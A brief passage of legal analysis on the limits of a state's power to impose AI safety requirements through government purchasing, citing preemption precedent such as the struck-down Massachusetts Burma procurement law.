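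The protection has limits. Both cases concerned labour law, and courts hearing a dispute about AI would have to work out what Congress intended. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised bidders for state contracts if they did business in Burma, because it interfered with federal sanctions. Congress could also write an AI law that expressly covers state purchasing. Until it does, a state that wants its safety requirements to survive a lawsuit should tie each one to the product it is buying and record why the product needs it.
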